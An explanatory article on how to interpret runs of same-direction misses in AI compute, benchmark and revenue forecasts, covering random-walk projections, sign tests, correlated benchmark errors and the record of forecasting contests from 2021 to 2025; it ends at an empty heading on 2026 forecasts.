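# How forecasters should update when AI compute and capability projections keep missing in the same direction

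## Trend projections and four explanations of repeated misses

A trend projection forecasts a quantity by extending its past trend. Forecasters use this method for quantities that have grown or shrunk at a fairly steady percentage rate for years, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the price of solar panels and, more recently, the computing power and money that go into artificial intelligence (AI). They need only a record of how fast the quantity has changed, not a theory of why. But if they project the wrong growth rate, every later forecast will miss in the same direction, and by more each year.

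Costa (2026) observes in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that AI forecasters often tie dated predictions to trends in test scores, computing power or release dates. When several projections in a row are too low, whether to raise the next one, and by how much, depends on why they were low. Luck, a faulty method, a change in the trend and slow learning by a competent forecaster can all produce the same run of misses.

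### Making a projection

When a quantity grows by about the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by about the same amount every year and so roughly follows a straight line. In base 2, each unit of the logarithm is one doubling, so the slope of the line is the number of doublings per year. The forecaster fits a line to the logarithms of past values, usually by least squares (choosing the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points), and extends it to a future date. Raising 2 to the line's value at that date gives the projection in ordinary units.

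The forecast also depends on where the extended line starts. Some forecasters leave the fitted line in place, so a year far above it barely changes the next forecast. Others use a random walk with drift, a model in which the series grows by a fixed average step plus a random shock that permanently changes its level. The forecast then starts from the latest observed value and adds the average step for each year ahead. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, describes the result as a trend line "re-anchored" on the last observation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, chose this model for technology costs because it gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fixed line.

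A careful forecaster adds a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, often 95%. In a random walk the variances of the yearly shocks add up. If one year's shock has standard deviation s, the forecast k years ahead has standard deviation s√k, so a four-year interval is twice as wide as a one-year interval. This holds only if the forecaster knows the true growth rate. In practice the rate is an estimate, and Farmer and Lafond split the error of a forecast τ years ahead accordingly:

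error = τ × (true growth rate − estimated growth rate) + sum of the shocks in those τ years

If a forecaster estimates the growth rate from m past yearly changes, the error of a forecast τ years ahead has variance s²(τ + τ²/m). The τ term comes from the future shocks and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated growth rate. A forecaster who extends ten years of data by another ten therefore has as much uncertainty from the growth rate as from all ten future shocks together.

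Neither term allows for a change in the trend. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave an interval for when AI would reach a certain level, but warned that it left out future changes in the trend and doubts about how well their test tasks resembled real work. They attributed most of their uncertainty to these two factors.

### What AI forecasters project

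Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, estimates that it has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, gives fivefold a year for language models since 2020, or one doubling every 5.2 months. Sixfold growth yields 1.5 times as much compute as fourfold growth after one year and 7.6 times as much after five, when compute has multiplied by 7,776 rather than 1,024. The actual compute used is also uncertain, since Costa found no training compute figure for 19 of 27 closed systems in the audit.

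Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets. In AI, the term mostly refers to large cloud companies' spending on data centres and chips, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year.

Capability is harder to express as a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Since no score can pass 100%, a straight line through the scores of improving models will eventually predict impossible ones. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes one remedy, an index that combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the same collaboration, extrapolates such a scale. Forecasters can extend the index without taking logarithms, because the best score has been rising by a roughly constant number of points a year.

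Time horizon, a measure devised by the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes successfully 50% of the time. METR's researchers time skilled people on software tasks, run the AI on the same tasks, fit an S-shaped curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI runs. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

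A change in the test can also look like a missed projection. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used a larger task set and new testing software, and it raised the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. The estimate rose by about 0.6 doublings with no change in the model.

### A worked series

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster projects that a quantity will double once a year for four years, starting from year 0, and does not revise the projection. In an ordinary year, growth differs from its average by a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings.

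| Year | Projection | Outcome | Forecast error | Growth in the year | Growth above the projected 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | +0.3 | 1.3 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.9 | +0.9 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.3 | +1.3 | 1.4 | +0.4 |

A forecast error, or miss, is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. In ordinary units, the forecaster expected the quantity to multiply by 16 over the four years, but it multiplied by 39.

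The year-4 outcome of 5.3 is more surprising if the forecaster knew the growth rate than if they had to estimate it. If they knew the rate was 1, the four-year standard deviation would be 0.3 × √4 = 0.6, and an interval of two standard deviations either side would run from 2.8 to 5.2, so the outcome falls just outside it. If they estimated the rate from ten earlier yearly changes, the standard deviation would be 0.3 × √(4 + 16/10), or 0.71, and the interval would run from 2.6 to 5.4, which includes the outcome.

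The errors in the table also show serial correlation, the tendency of one error to resemble the error before it, because each error includes the previous one. The year-3 error of +0.9, for example, is the year-2 error of +0.5 plus 0.4 of new growth above the projection. Treating the four errors as independent evidence would count the first year's surprise four times. For this reason, *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) tests for serial correlation by comparing forecasts whose periods do not overlap. The last column of the worked series lists the errors for non-overlapping periods, which average +0.325.

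Errors can be serially correlated and still unbiased, meaning that they average zero. For example, they can stay positive for years, then negative for years, and cancel out. *Evaluating the regression model*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, says that a model with serially correlated errors still gives unbiased forecasts. Its prediction intervals are usually wider than they need to be, because the model leaves usable information in its errors.

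### Four explanations of the run

One possible explanation is chance: average growth really is one doubling a year, and the quantity happened to grow faster for four years. Nau notes that even computer-generated random walks almost always contain interesting-looking patterns, because people are quick to see order in them. If the misses are due to chance, the projected growth rate should stay at 1. A forecaster using a random walk adds that growth to the latest value and projects 6.3 for year 5. A forecaster using the fixed line projects 5, which implies that the quantity will shrink after growing by at least 1.2 doublings every year.

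Systematic bias is a persistent fault in the forecasting method that makes its errors fall mostly in one direction. Perhaps the quantity was always growing by about 1.3 doublings a year, but the forecaster lowered the estimate out of caution or fitted the trend to a period that included some slow early years. Correcting the method by adding the average shortfall of 0.325 to the projected step gives a growth rate of 1.325 and a year-5 forecast of 6.6. Without a correction, the next miss will probably be positive again. Other projections made with the same method also need checking for this fault.

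A structural break is a change in the process behind the numbers, after which the old trend no longer holds and forecasts based on data from before the break miss. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, express it as a regression whose coefficients change at the break date. A straight trend has two coefficients that can change, its level and its slope. A level shift is a one-off jump that leaves the growth rate unchanged. A jump of 0.3 in year 1 would have produced outcomes of 1.3, 2.3, 3.3 and 4.3, and an error of +0.3 every time. The forecaster should then start from the new level and keep adding 1 a year. A slope change is a change in the growth rate, and it makes the errors widen each year, as they do in the table. If the slope changed in year 0, the four new steps average 1.325 and the forecast is 6.6, the same as for a biased method. If it changed only at the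 start of year 3, the new rate is 1.4 and the forecast is 6.7, based on only two observations.

The forecaster may also be doing nothing wrong. Someone who starts from a reasonable growth estimate of 1, and knows that luck alone can shift a single year's growth by 0.3, should move only part of the way towards each new result. The learning effect is the change that earlier errors cause in a forecaster's method or beliefs. Suppose that this forecaster, unlike the one in the table, issues a new forecast each year from the latest outcome, and moves the estimated growth rate, say, a fifth of the way towards the growth just observed. The one-year misses are then +0.30, +0.14, +0.31 and +0.25. All four are positive, even though the forecaster responded to each one. The estimated rate has risen to 1.2, and the forecast for year 5 is 6.5.

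In simulations by Farmer and colleagues, forecasters who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but start from beliefs centred in the wrong place, make biased and serially correlated errors for decades when the data reveal little about long-run behaviour. The pattern does not appear if their starting beliefs are centred on the truth.

An observer who mistakes learning for bias may count the same misses twice. The learner's four misses average +0.25, and the learner has already used them to raise the estimate. If the observer treats them as a fixed fault and adds 0.25 to the forecast of 6.5, the result is 6.75, which implies growth of 1.45 doublings in year 5, more than in any year on record.

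### Why the signs cannot settle it

A forecaster who knows only that the last four projections were too low cannot choose among these explanations, because all of them fit four positive errors, including the level shift with its constant error of +0.3. Yet their forecasts for year 5 range from 5 to 6.7 doublings, or from a 32-fold to a 104-fold increase.

The sizes of the errors help somewhat in choosing between the explanations. A single level shift in year 1 would have left the errors flat, but they grew. Temporary shocks around a fixed line would need a year-4 shock of 1.3, more than four standard deviations, so there is little reason to forecast 5. But a biased method and a slope change in year 0 can produce exactly the same outcomes and errors, and only growth before year 0 can distinguish them. If the quantity was already growing by 1.3 a year, the method was at fault. If it was growing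 by 1, the method was sound until the trend changed. This check still requires a judgement about how much history to use, because Nau warns that the estimated step in a random walk with drift is very sensitive to that choice. Recognising a learner requires the successive forecasts as well as the outcomes, because a projection that nobody revises can't show learning.

Telling a lucky random walk from a slope change is even harder, because in both cases the quantity moves away from the old line and does not come back. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests that distinguish accumulating shocks from broken trends as one of three major innovations in the field, but those tests need long records. Farmer and Lafond's technology series often had only 15 or 20 yearly points, and they judged most of the series much too short to test whether shocks accumulate, while the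 worked series has only four points.

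## How much evidence a run of same-direction misses carries

Before choosing among explanations for a run of misses, a forecaster should work out how often chance would produce one. The simplest calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Four in a row are then all positive with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, and all negative with the same probability, so they share a sign with probability 1/8.

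Statisticians call this the sign test. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, point out that it works for errors of any distribution, even one that changes from year to year, but only if the errors are independent. With four errors, the lowest probability the test can give is 1/8, so it can't rule out chance at the usual 5% level. That takes six errors with the same sign. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the ranking of the errors by size, but it too gives 1/8 when all four errors are positive.

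### One projection checked every year

The four errors in the worked series are not independent, because each later error includes the one before it. A two-year example shows how this affects the count. Suppose the projected growth rate is correct and the shocks in the two years, x₁ and x₂, are independent draws from the same symmetric distribution. The error is then x₁ after one year and x₁ + x₂ after two.

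The first error is positive half the time. When it is, the second error is also positive if the second shock is positive, which happens half the time. If the second shock is negative, the second error is positive only if x₂ is smaller in size than x₁. This also happens half the time, because both sizes come from the same distribution. Given a positive first error, the second is therefore positive with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the probability that both are positive is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the errors were independent, that probability would be 1/4.

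The mathematician Erik Sparre Andersen proved the general result. If shocks accumulate, the probability that the first n errors are all positive is

C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For n = 4 this is 70/256, or 27%. All four errors are negative equally often, so luck alone puts them on the same side 55% of the time.

| Errors in the run | Chance that independent errors share a sign | Chance that accumulating errors share a sign |
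|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 55% |
| 6 | 3% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |

*An application of Sparre Andersen's fluctuation theorem* (Berger and Béthencourt, 2023) also gives the formula as a product, which for four years is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8. Each factor is the chance that a run of positive errors lasts another year. After three positive errors, a fourth has a probability of 7/8 even if the projection is sound, so it adds little evidence against the projection.

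When errors accumulate, the least likely result for a sound projection is to be too low about as often as it is too high, though people tend to expect that balance. A theorem in *A View From The Bridge Spanning Combinatorics and Probability* (2021) gives the probability of each possible number of positive errors. With four errors, the chances of none, one, two, three and four being positive are 27%, 16%, 14%, 16% and 27%.

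Evidence grows very slowly as the run gets longer. *On the first positive position of a random walker* (Godrèche and Luck, 2025) shows that the probability that all n errors are positive shrinks roughly as 1/√(πn). A forecaster would have to check the same projection for about 510 years before the probability of every error falling on the same side dropped to 5%.

These figures do not depend on the size of the shocks or on whether they follow a bell curve. Godrèche and Luck's version covers any continuous symmetric distribution, including those with shocks so extreme that the variance is infinite. Berger and Béthencourt show that the shocks need not be independent, provided that reordering them or flipping any of their signs leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. For example, all four years could share the same unknown volatility. The figures do depend on symmetry. If rare large jumps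 offset frequent small shortfalls, a run above the projection and a run below it have different probabilities. *Universal First-passage Properties of Discrete-time Random Walks and Levy Flights* (2009) gives a more general theorem for this case.

A run of misses that often happens by chance can still be evidence of a wrong growth rate if it happens more often when the rate is wrong. Suppose true growth in the worked series is 1.3 doublings a year and the shocks are normally distributed. The general formula that Berger and Béthencourt state then gives an 80% chance that all four accumulated errors are positive. The run is about three times as likely under growth of 1.3 as under the projected growth of 1. That is some evidence against the projection, but not enough to convince anyone who began with good reason to trust it.

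### Forecasts with overlapping horizons

Issuing a new forecast each year from the latest outcome stops old shocks from accumulating indefinitely. But many AI forecasts look several years ahead, so a forecaster may issue the next one long before the last comes due. Suppose someone makes a three-year forecast at the end of every year, using the correct growth rate. The forecast made in year 0 misses by the sum of the shocks in years 1, 2 and 3, and the forecast made in year 1 misses by the sum of those in years 2, 3 and 4. These errors share two of their three yearly shocks, so their correlation is 2/3. Forecasts made two years apart share one shock and have a correlation of 1/3. If the only shock were +0.9 in year 3, three successive forecasts would each be too low by 0.9.

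According to Diebold and Lopez, the errors of optimal forecasts made k periods ahead can be correlated when the forecasts are up to k − 1 periods apart, but not further. Correlated errors in three-year forecasts made four years apart would therefore suggest a fault, while correlated errors in those made in successive years would not.

The overlap also reduces how much forecasters can learn about the average miss from these errors. Four successive three-year errors cover six yearly shocks, and the middle two shocks each appear in three of the errors. If s² is the variance of one year's shock, each error has variance 3s² and the average of the four has variance 1.75s². The average of four independent errors would have variance 0.75s². The four overlapping errors therefore give as much information about the average miss as 3/1.75, or about 1.7, independent ones.

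Diebold and Lopez describe one remedy, which is to divide the errors into k series of non-overlapping forecasts and test each series separately. With three series, each must be tested at a threshold of 1.7% to keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%. The sign test needs at least seven errors in a series to reach that threshold, and seven three-year forecasts placed end to end cover 21 years. The forecaster can instead test only one series at the full 5%, but this discards the other forecasts.

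Zarnowitz (1983), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, dealt with the same problem in surveys of American business forecasters, who predicted output, inflation and other quantities several quarters ahead. Zarnowitz noted that errors over spans that start on the same date and end on different dates are "necessarily intercorrelated", and therefore broke each long forecast into the change it implied for each quarter, so that the target periods no longer overlapped.

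Zarnowitz also counted repeated errors against a forecaster only if the forecaster could have known about the earlier ones in time. This matters for long-range AI forecasts. Someone who makes a three-year forecast every year has issued three before the first comes due. All three may be too low even if the forecaster learns from every completed forecast, although the interim outcomes may have given some warning.

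### Testing the yearly steps

The equivalent of Zarnowitz's remedy for the worked series is to use the yearly excesses over projected growth, which are +0.3, +0.2, +0.4 and +0.4. The coin-toss calculation is valid for these numbers and gives 1/8, but it ignores their size.

The four yearly shocks have a mean of 0.325. If the yearly shock has a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of four shocks has a standard error (the typical distance of such a mean from its true value) of 0.3/√4 = 0.15. The observed mean is therefore 0.325/0.15, or 2.2, standard errors from zero. If the shocks are normally distributed, chance would produce a mean at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Dividing the year-4 error of 1.3 by its standard deviation of 0.6 gives the same result, because the three earlier accumulated errors add no information about average growth beyond what the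 last one contains.

The sizes of the misses can change the conclusion even when their signs stay the same. Four yearly excesses of +0.05 would also have probability 1/8 on the sign test, but their mean would be only a third of a standard error from zero, which is no reason to doubt the projection. Excesses of +0.9, +0.7, −0.1 and +0.8 are not all in the same direction, but their mean is 3.8 standard errors from zero, which is much stronger evidence against the projected rate than the worked series provides.

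In the worked series, the signs of the accumulated errors are about three times as likely if true growth is 1.3 as if it is 1. The signs of the yearly excesses are about eight times as likely, and their sizes about ten times. These ratios are high partly because 1.3 is close to the growth the series happened to show. With 1.1 in place of 1.3, the sizes are only 3.4 times as likely as under growth of 1.

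The test requires a known standard deviation. For independent, normally distributed errors of one-period forecasts, Diebold and Lopez recommend the ordinary t-test, which estimates the standard deviation from the errors themselves. In the worked series that estimate is only 0.1, because the four excesses are so similar, and the mean is 6.8 standard errors from zero. But four numbers give a poor estimate of spread, so the 0.3 from the longer record is a safer estimate, even though excesses this similar would occur only about 4% of the time if the true standard deviation were 0.3.

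The evidence is also weaker if the forecaster estimated the growth rate from ten earlier yearly changes, because the year-4 error then has the wider standard deviation of 0.71. The result is then only 1.8 standard errors from zero, and a result at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

The test also cannot distinguish a slope change from a level shift. A single jump of 1.3 in year 1, followed by three years of growth exactly as projected, would give the same mean and the same result.

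### Several indicators, one surprise

A forecaster who can't wait for more years of results may grade more indicators instead. But one unexpectedly good model can raise scores on ten AI benchmarks at once, so if all ten beat their forecasts in the same year, they may provide fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence.

If n errors have the same variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, then their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent errors:

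m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ = 2, where ρ is the correlation. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits for forecasts and other estimates with correlated errors. They found that the loss of precision can be remarkably large and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

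The signs are less informative too. Benchmark errors have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, each is the sum of its own shock and a common shock, all drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution. All ten errors are positive when the negative of the common shock is lower than all ten separate shocks. Since these eleven values are independent draws from the same distribution, that happens with probability 1/11. All ten errors are negative with the same probability, so they share a sign with probability 2/11, or 18%, compared with 0.2% if they were independent.

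How strongly real benchmarks correlate depends on which ones researchers choose and what they adjust for. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of twelve benchmarks for leading models, with all the correlations positive. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, compared 51 models on twelve tests of the spatial and visual skills robots need. They found an average correlation of 0.487, which fell to 0.250 after they removed the part of each score that general ability predicted.

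| Set of benchmarks | Number | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Leading models, Zhu | 12 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| Physical AI, Navasardyan and Davtyan | 12 | 0.487 | 1.9 |
| Physical AI, general ability removed | 12 | 0.250 | 3.2 |

These are correlations between scores, measured across models, but the formula uses correlations between forecast errors. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor behind Zhu's benchmarks. Projections already include this steady progress, so 0.79 probably overstates how closely the errors move together. The 0.250 is probably too low, because an unexpected rise in general ability would make many forecasts miss together. Zhu also cites work by Kearns on an older set of models, where the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48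 after an adjustment for model scale. A value near 0.5 is a reasonable working assumption until someone measures the correlation between errors directly.

On that assumption, a forecaster should be slow to treat misses on similar benchmarks as independent. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in one 2022 tournament, language models beat expectations on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts). With a correlation of 0.5, three such misses carry as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones.

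### Choosing what to grade

All these probabilities assume that the forecaster chose which errors to count before seeing them. Often somebody notices a run first and then asks how unlikely it was. Suppose an analyst follows 20 unrelated indicators, each with a sound projection and independent yearly errors. The chance that at least one shows four positive errors in a row over four years is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or 72%. If the analyst instead checks 20 old projections whose errors accumulate from year to year, an average of five or six will be too low in all four years.

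Choosing the period after the fact has a similar effect. A record of ten independent yearly errors contains at least four in a row with the same sign 46% of the time. An analyst who starts counting at the beginning of the run and reports a probability of 1/8 ignores the other years in which a run could have begun.

The choice of indicators can even determine whether forecasters appear too cautious or too bold. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a forecasting competition and found no bias when all of them were pooled. But the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Grouping the questions by subject is legitimate, since the subjects were clear before the outcomes, and the difference between benchmarks and computing power was too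 large to put down to chance. Still, the underestimates on benchmarks support a claim about benchmark forecasts, not about forecasts of AI progress in general.

Companies also select which results to publish. Navasardyan and Davtyan note that developers of physical-AI models report each new model's results on a hand-picked set of benchmarks, and that these sets barely overlap. If a company leaves out tests its model did badly on, anyone grading forecasts against published scores will see too many positive errors.

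The best protection is to fix the list of questions and the rule for scoring them in advance. Zhu did something similar when selecting benchmarks, keeping those with scores for at least 60 models and confirming that threshold by counting the scores without looking at their values. Surveys that set their questions at the start of the year offer the same protection. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one in which respondents underestimated some outcomes, such as AI companies' revenue, and overestimated others, such as public concern about AI.

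Fixed questions don't help if forecasters can choose which of them to answer. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*, the forecaster Eli Lifland reported scoring better than most others on one platform, but added that the gap was somewhat inflated, since Lifland had sometimes picked questions because the other forecasters seemed very wrong.

### "Faster than expected" and AI timelines

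That post also prompted an exchange about what benchmark misses imply for AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach human level or transform society. Lifland and most other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. A commenter argued that because all the forecasts seemed to be wrong in the "things happened faster than we expected" direction, human-level AI would probably also arrive sooner than expected. The commenter also suggested relying less on detailed theories of AI, which mostly seemed to turn out wrong, and more on how long other hard technical problems had taken. On that basis alone, the commenter's median was about 35 years, which they then reduced because machine learning was progressing quickly.

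Lifland replied that people should not "update too strongly on these few data points". An earlier analysis of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus had found weak, inconclusive evidence of the opposite error, that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. Lifland considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average question in that analysis, but not by enough to outweigh the analysis as a whole.

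The reply is right about the count. Two errors with a correlation of 0.5 share a sign two-thirds of the time, so the shared direction of the MATH and MMLU misses provides almost no evidence. "All the forecasts" also described only the misses that people were discussing, and the Metaculus questions had not gone the same way. But the commenter could have made a better argument from the size of the misses. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, an analysis of the same forecasts, Lifland agreed that progress had been very surprising. The MATH result of 50.3% was even more of an outlier under Lifland's own forecast than under the forecasters' combined one. A single miss that large is good evidence that the forecasting method for that benchmark was wrong.

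Lifland's median date for transformative AI moved from roughly 2060 to around 2050, and the estimated chance of it by 2036 rose from a little over 10% to about 20%. The MATH result was one of several reasons. Lifland described the method behind the adjustment as very brittle because it relied on an intuitive sense of how surprising the result was, without a clear model of which abilities AI still lacked.

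The statistics in this section can't supply that model. They can show that a forecast growth rate for MATH scores was too low, but getting from there to a date for human-level AI requires a view about how much benchmarks matter. Epoch AI points out in its analysis of the 2025 survey that someone can expect fast benchmark progress and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. In that survey, people who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 did forecast faster benchmark progress, but they were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

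## The record of AI capability forecasts

Since 2016, several groups have asked people for dated forecasts of AI progress and later checked them. Many forecasters relied on judgement as well as past trends, but the same convention works for their errors, so an event that came earlier than forecast has a positive error.

### Benchmark contests, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. *AI forecasting one year in* covers the first round. On MATH, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7% and the outcome was 50.3%, about the level the forecasters had projected for 2025. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the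 outcome was 68%. The forecasters had thought both outcomes very unlikely. Their forecasts were also somewhat too low on a video-recognition benchmark, but too high on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand inputs designed to fool them.

The direction of the MATH error depended on a coincidence of timing. The improvement came from one language model, Minerva, whose developers published its score on the day the forecasts came due. If they had published it a day later, the best score on record would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high instead of far too low. The result was still a surprise. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group, Samotsvety, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning the group had thought the score would probably be lower even four years later.

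Steinhardt registered his own forecast for the next round. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he reported that the MATH outcome of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of that forecast and the MMLU outcome at the 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. Metaculus users did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were far too low on MMLU for the second year running. They could have avoided part of that error, because Steinhardt had warned a year earlier that their median of 72.5% looked too low, given that combining two existing models would already give about 74%.

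Forecasts in the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, were too low on benchmarks but too high on computing power and research papers. Prieto adds that forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but chance could explain the error. The overestimate of computing power is weak evidence about AI training, because some questions concerned a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The forecasts were also overconfident, because outcomes below a forecast's median were more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

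### Forecasts made just before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and experts on AI and other risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

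| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes are not independent, so multiplying these probabilities would overstate how surprising the results were. But the chance of all four cannexceed the chance of the least likely one, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

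The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about new technology does not explain their errors on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual participants in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

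Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100–180 million. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper called this a massive underestimate on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023. Cotra expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025.

Cotra and Piper also reviewed two surveys in which Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The 2016 respondents were reasonably accurate overall, though they underestimated progress in language and programming and overestimated it in games and robotics. The mid-2022 respondents did worse. They thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering easily searchable factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

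### The 2025 AI Digest survey

In December 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and Epoch AI judged that the group probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world.

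| Question | Latest value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
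| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 points |

The FrontierMath median nearly matched the final result, but it combines forecasts from two groups that erred in opposite directions. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median among people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median among those who answered afterward was about 10% above it. Epoch AI suggests that the second group overreacted slightly to the jump.

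Epoch AI first called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, based on a best score of 66.3%. It later updated that score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters and the graders were using somewhat different versions of the test.

Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought the tasks were hard and did not extend the existing trend. Many others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these might suggest that their models were dangerous. This second group misjudged what companies would publish rather than what their models could do. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, as often happens once models start doing well on a benchmark. Epoch AI found their arguments reasonable and could not fully explain why the score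 stopped near 81%.

The revenue forecast had the largest proportional error. The outcome was 1.9 times the median forecast, or 0.93 doublings above it. Part of the miss came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the three companies' combined revenue was running at about $6.4 billion a year. If respondents multiplied the survey's figure by an expected growth factor, as many of their explanations suggest, the old baseline accounts for 0.45 doublings of the miss. The other 0.48 came from underestimated growth, because revenue rose about 4.8-fold and the median forecast implied 3.4-fold.

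Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained the outcome, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. So the revenue outcome surprised many respondents even after they allowed for uncertainty.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both ratings. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though respondents had put the chance of that at only 30%. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons of these kinds.

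Cotra took the survey before the o3 announcement and later graded the answers on Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and had forecast revenue of about $17 billion. She pointed out that this reversed the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### Forecasts for 2026

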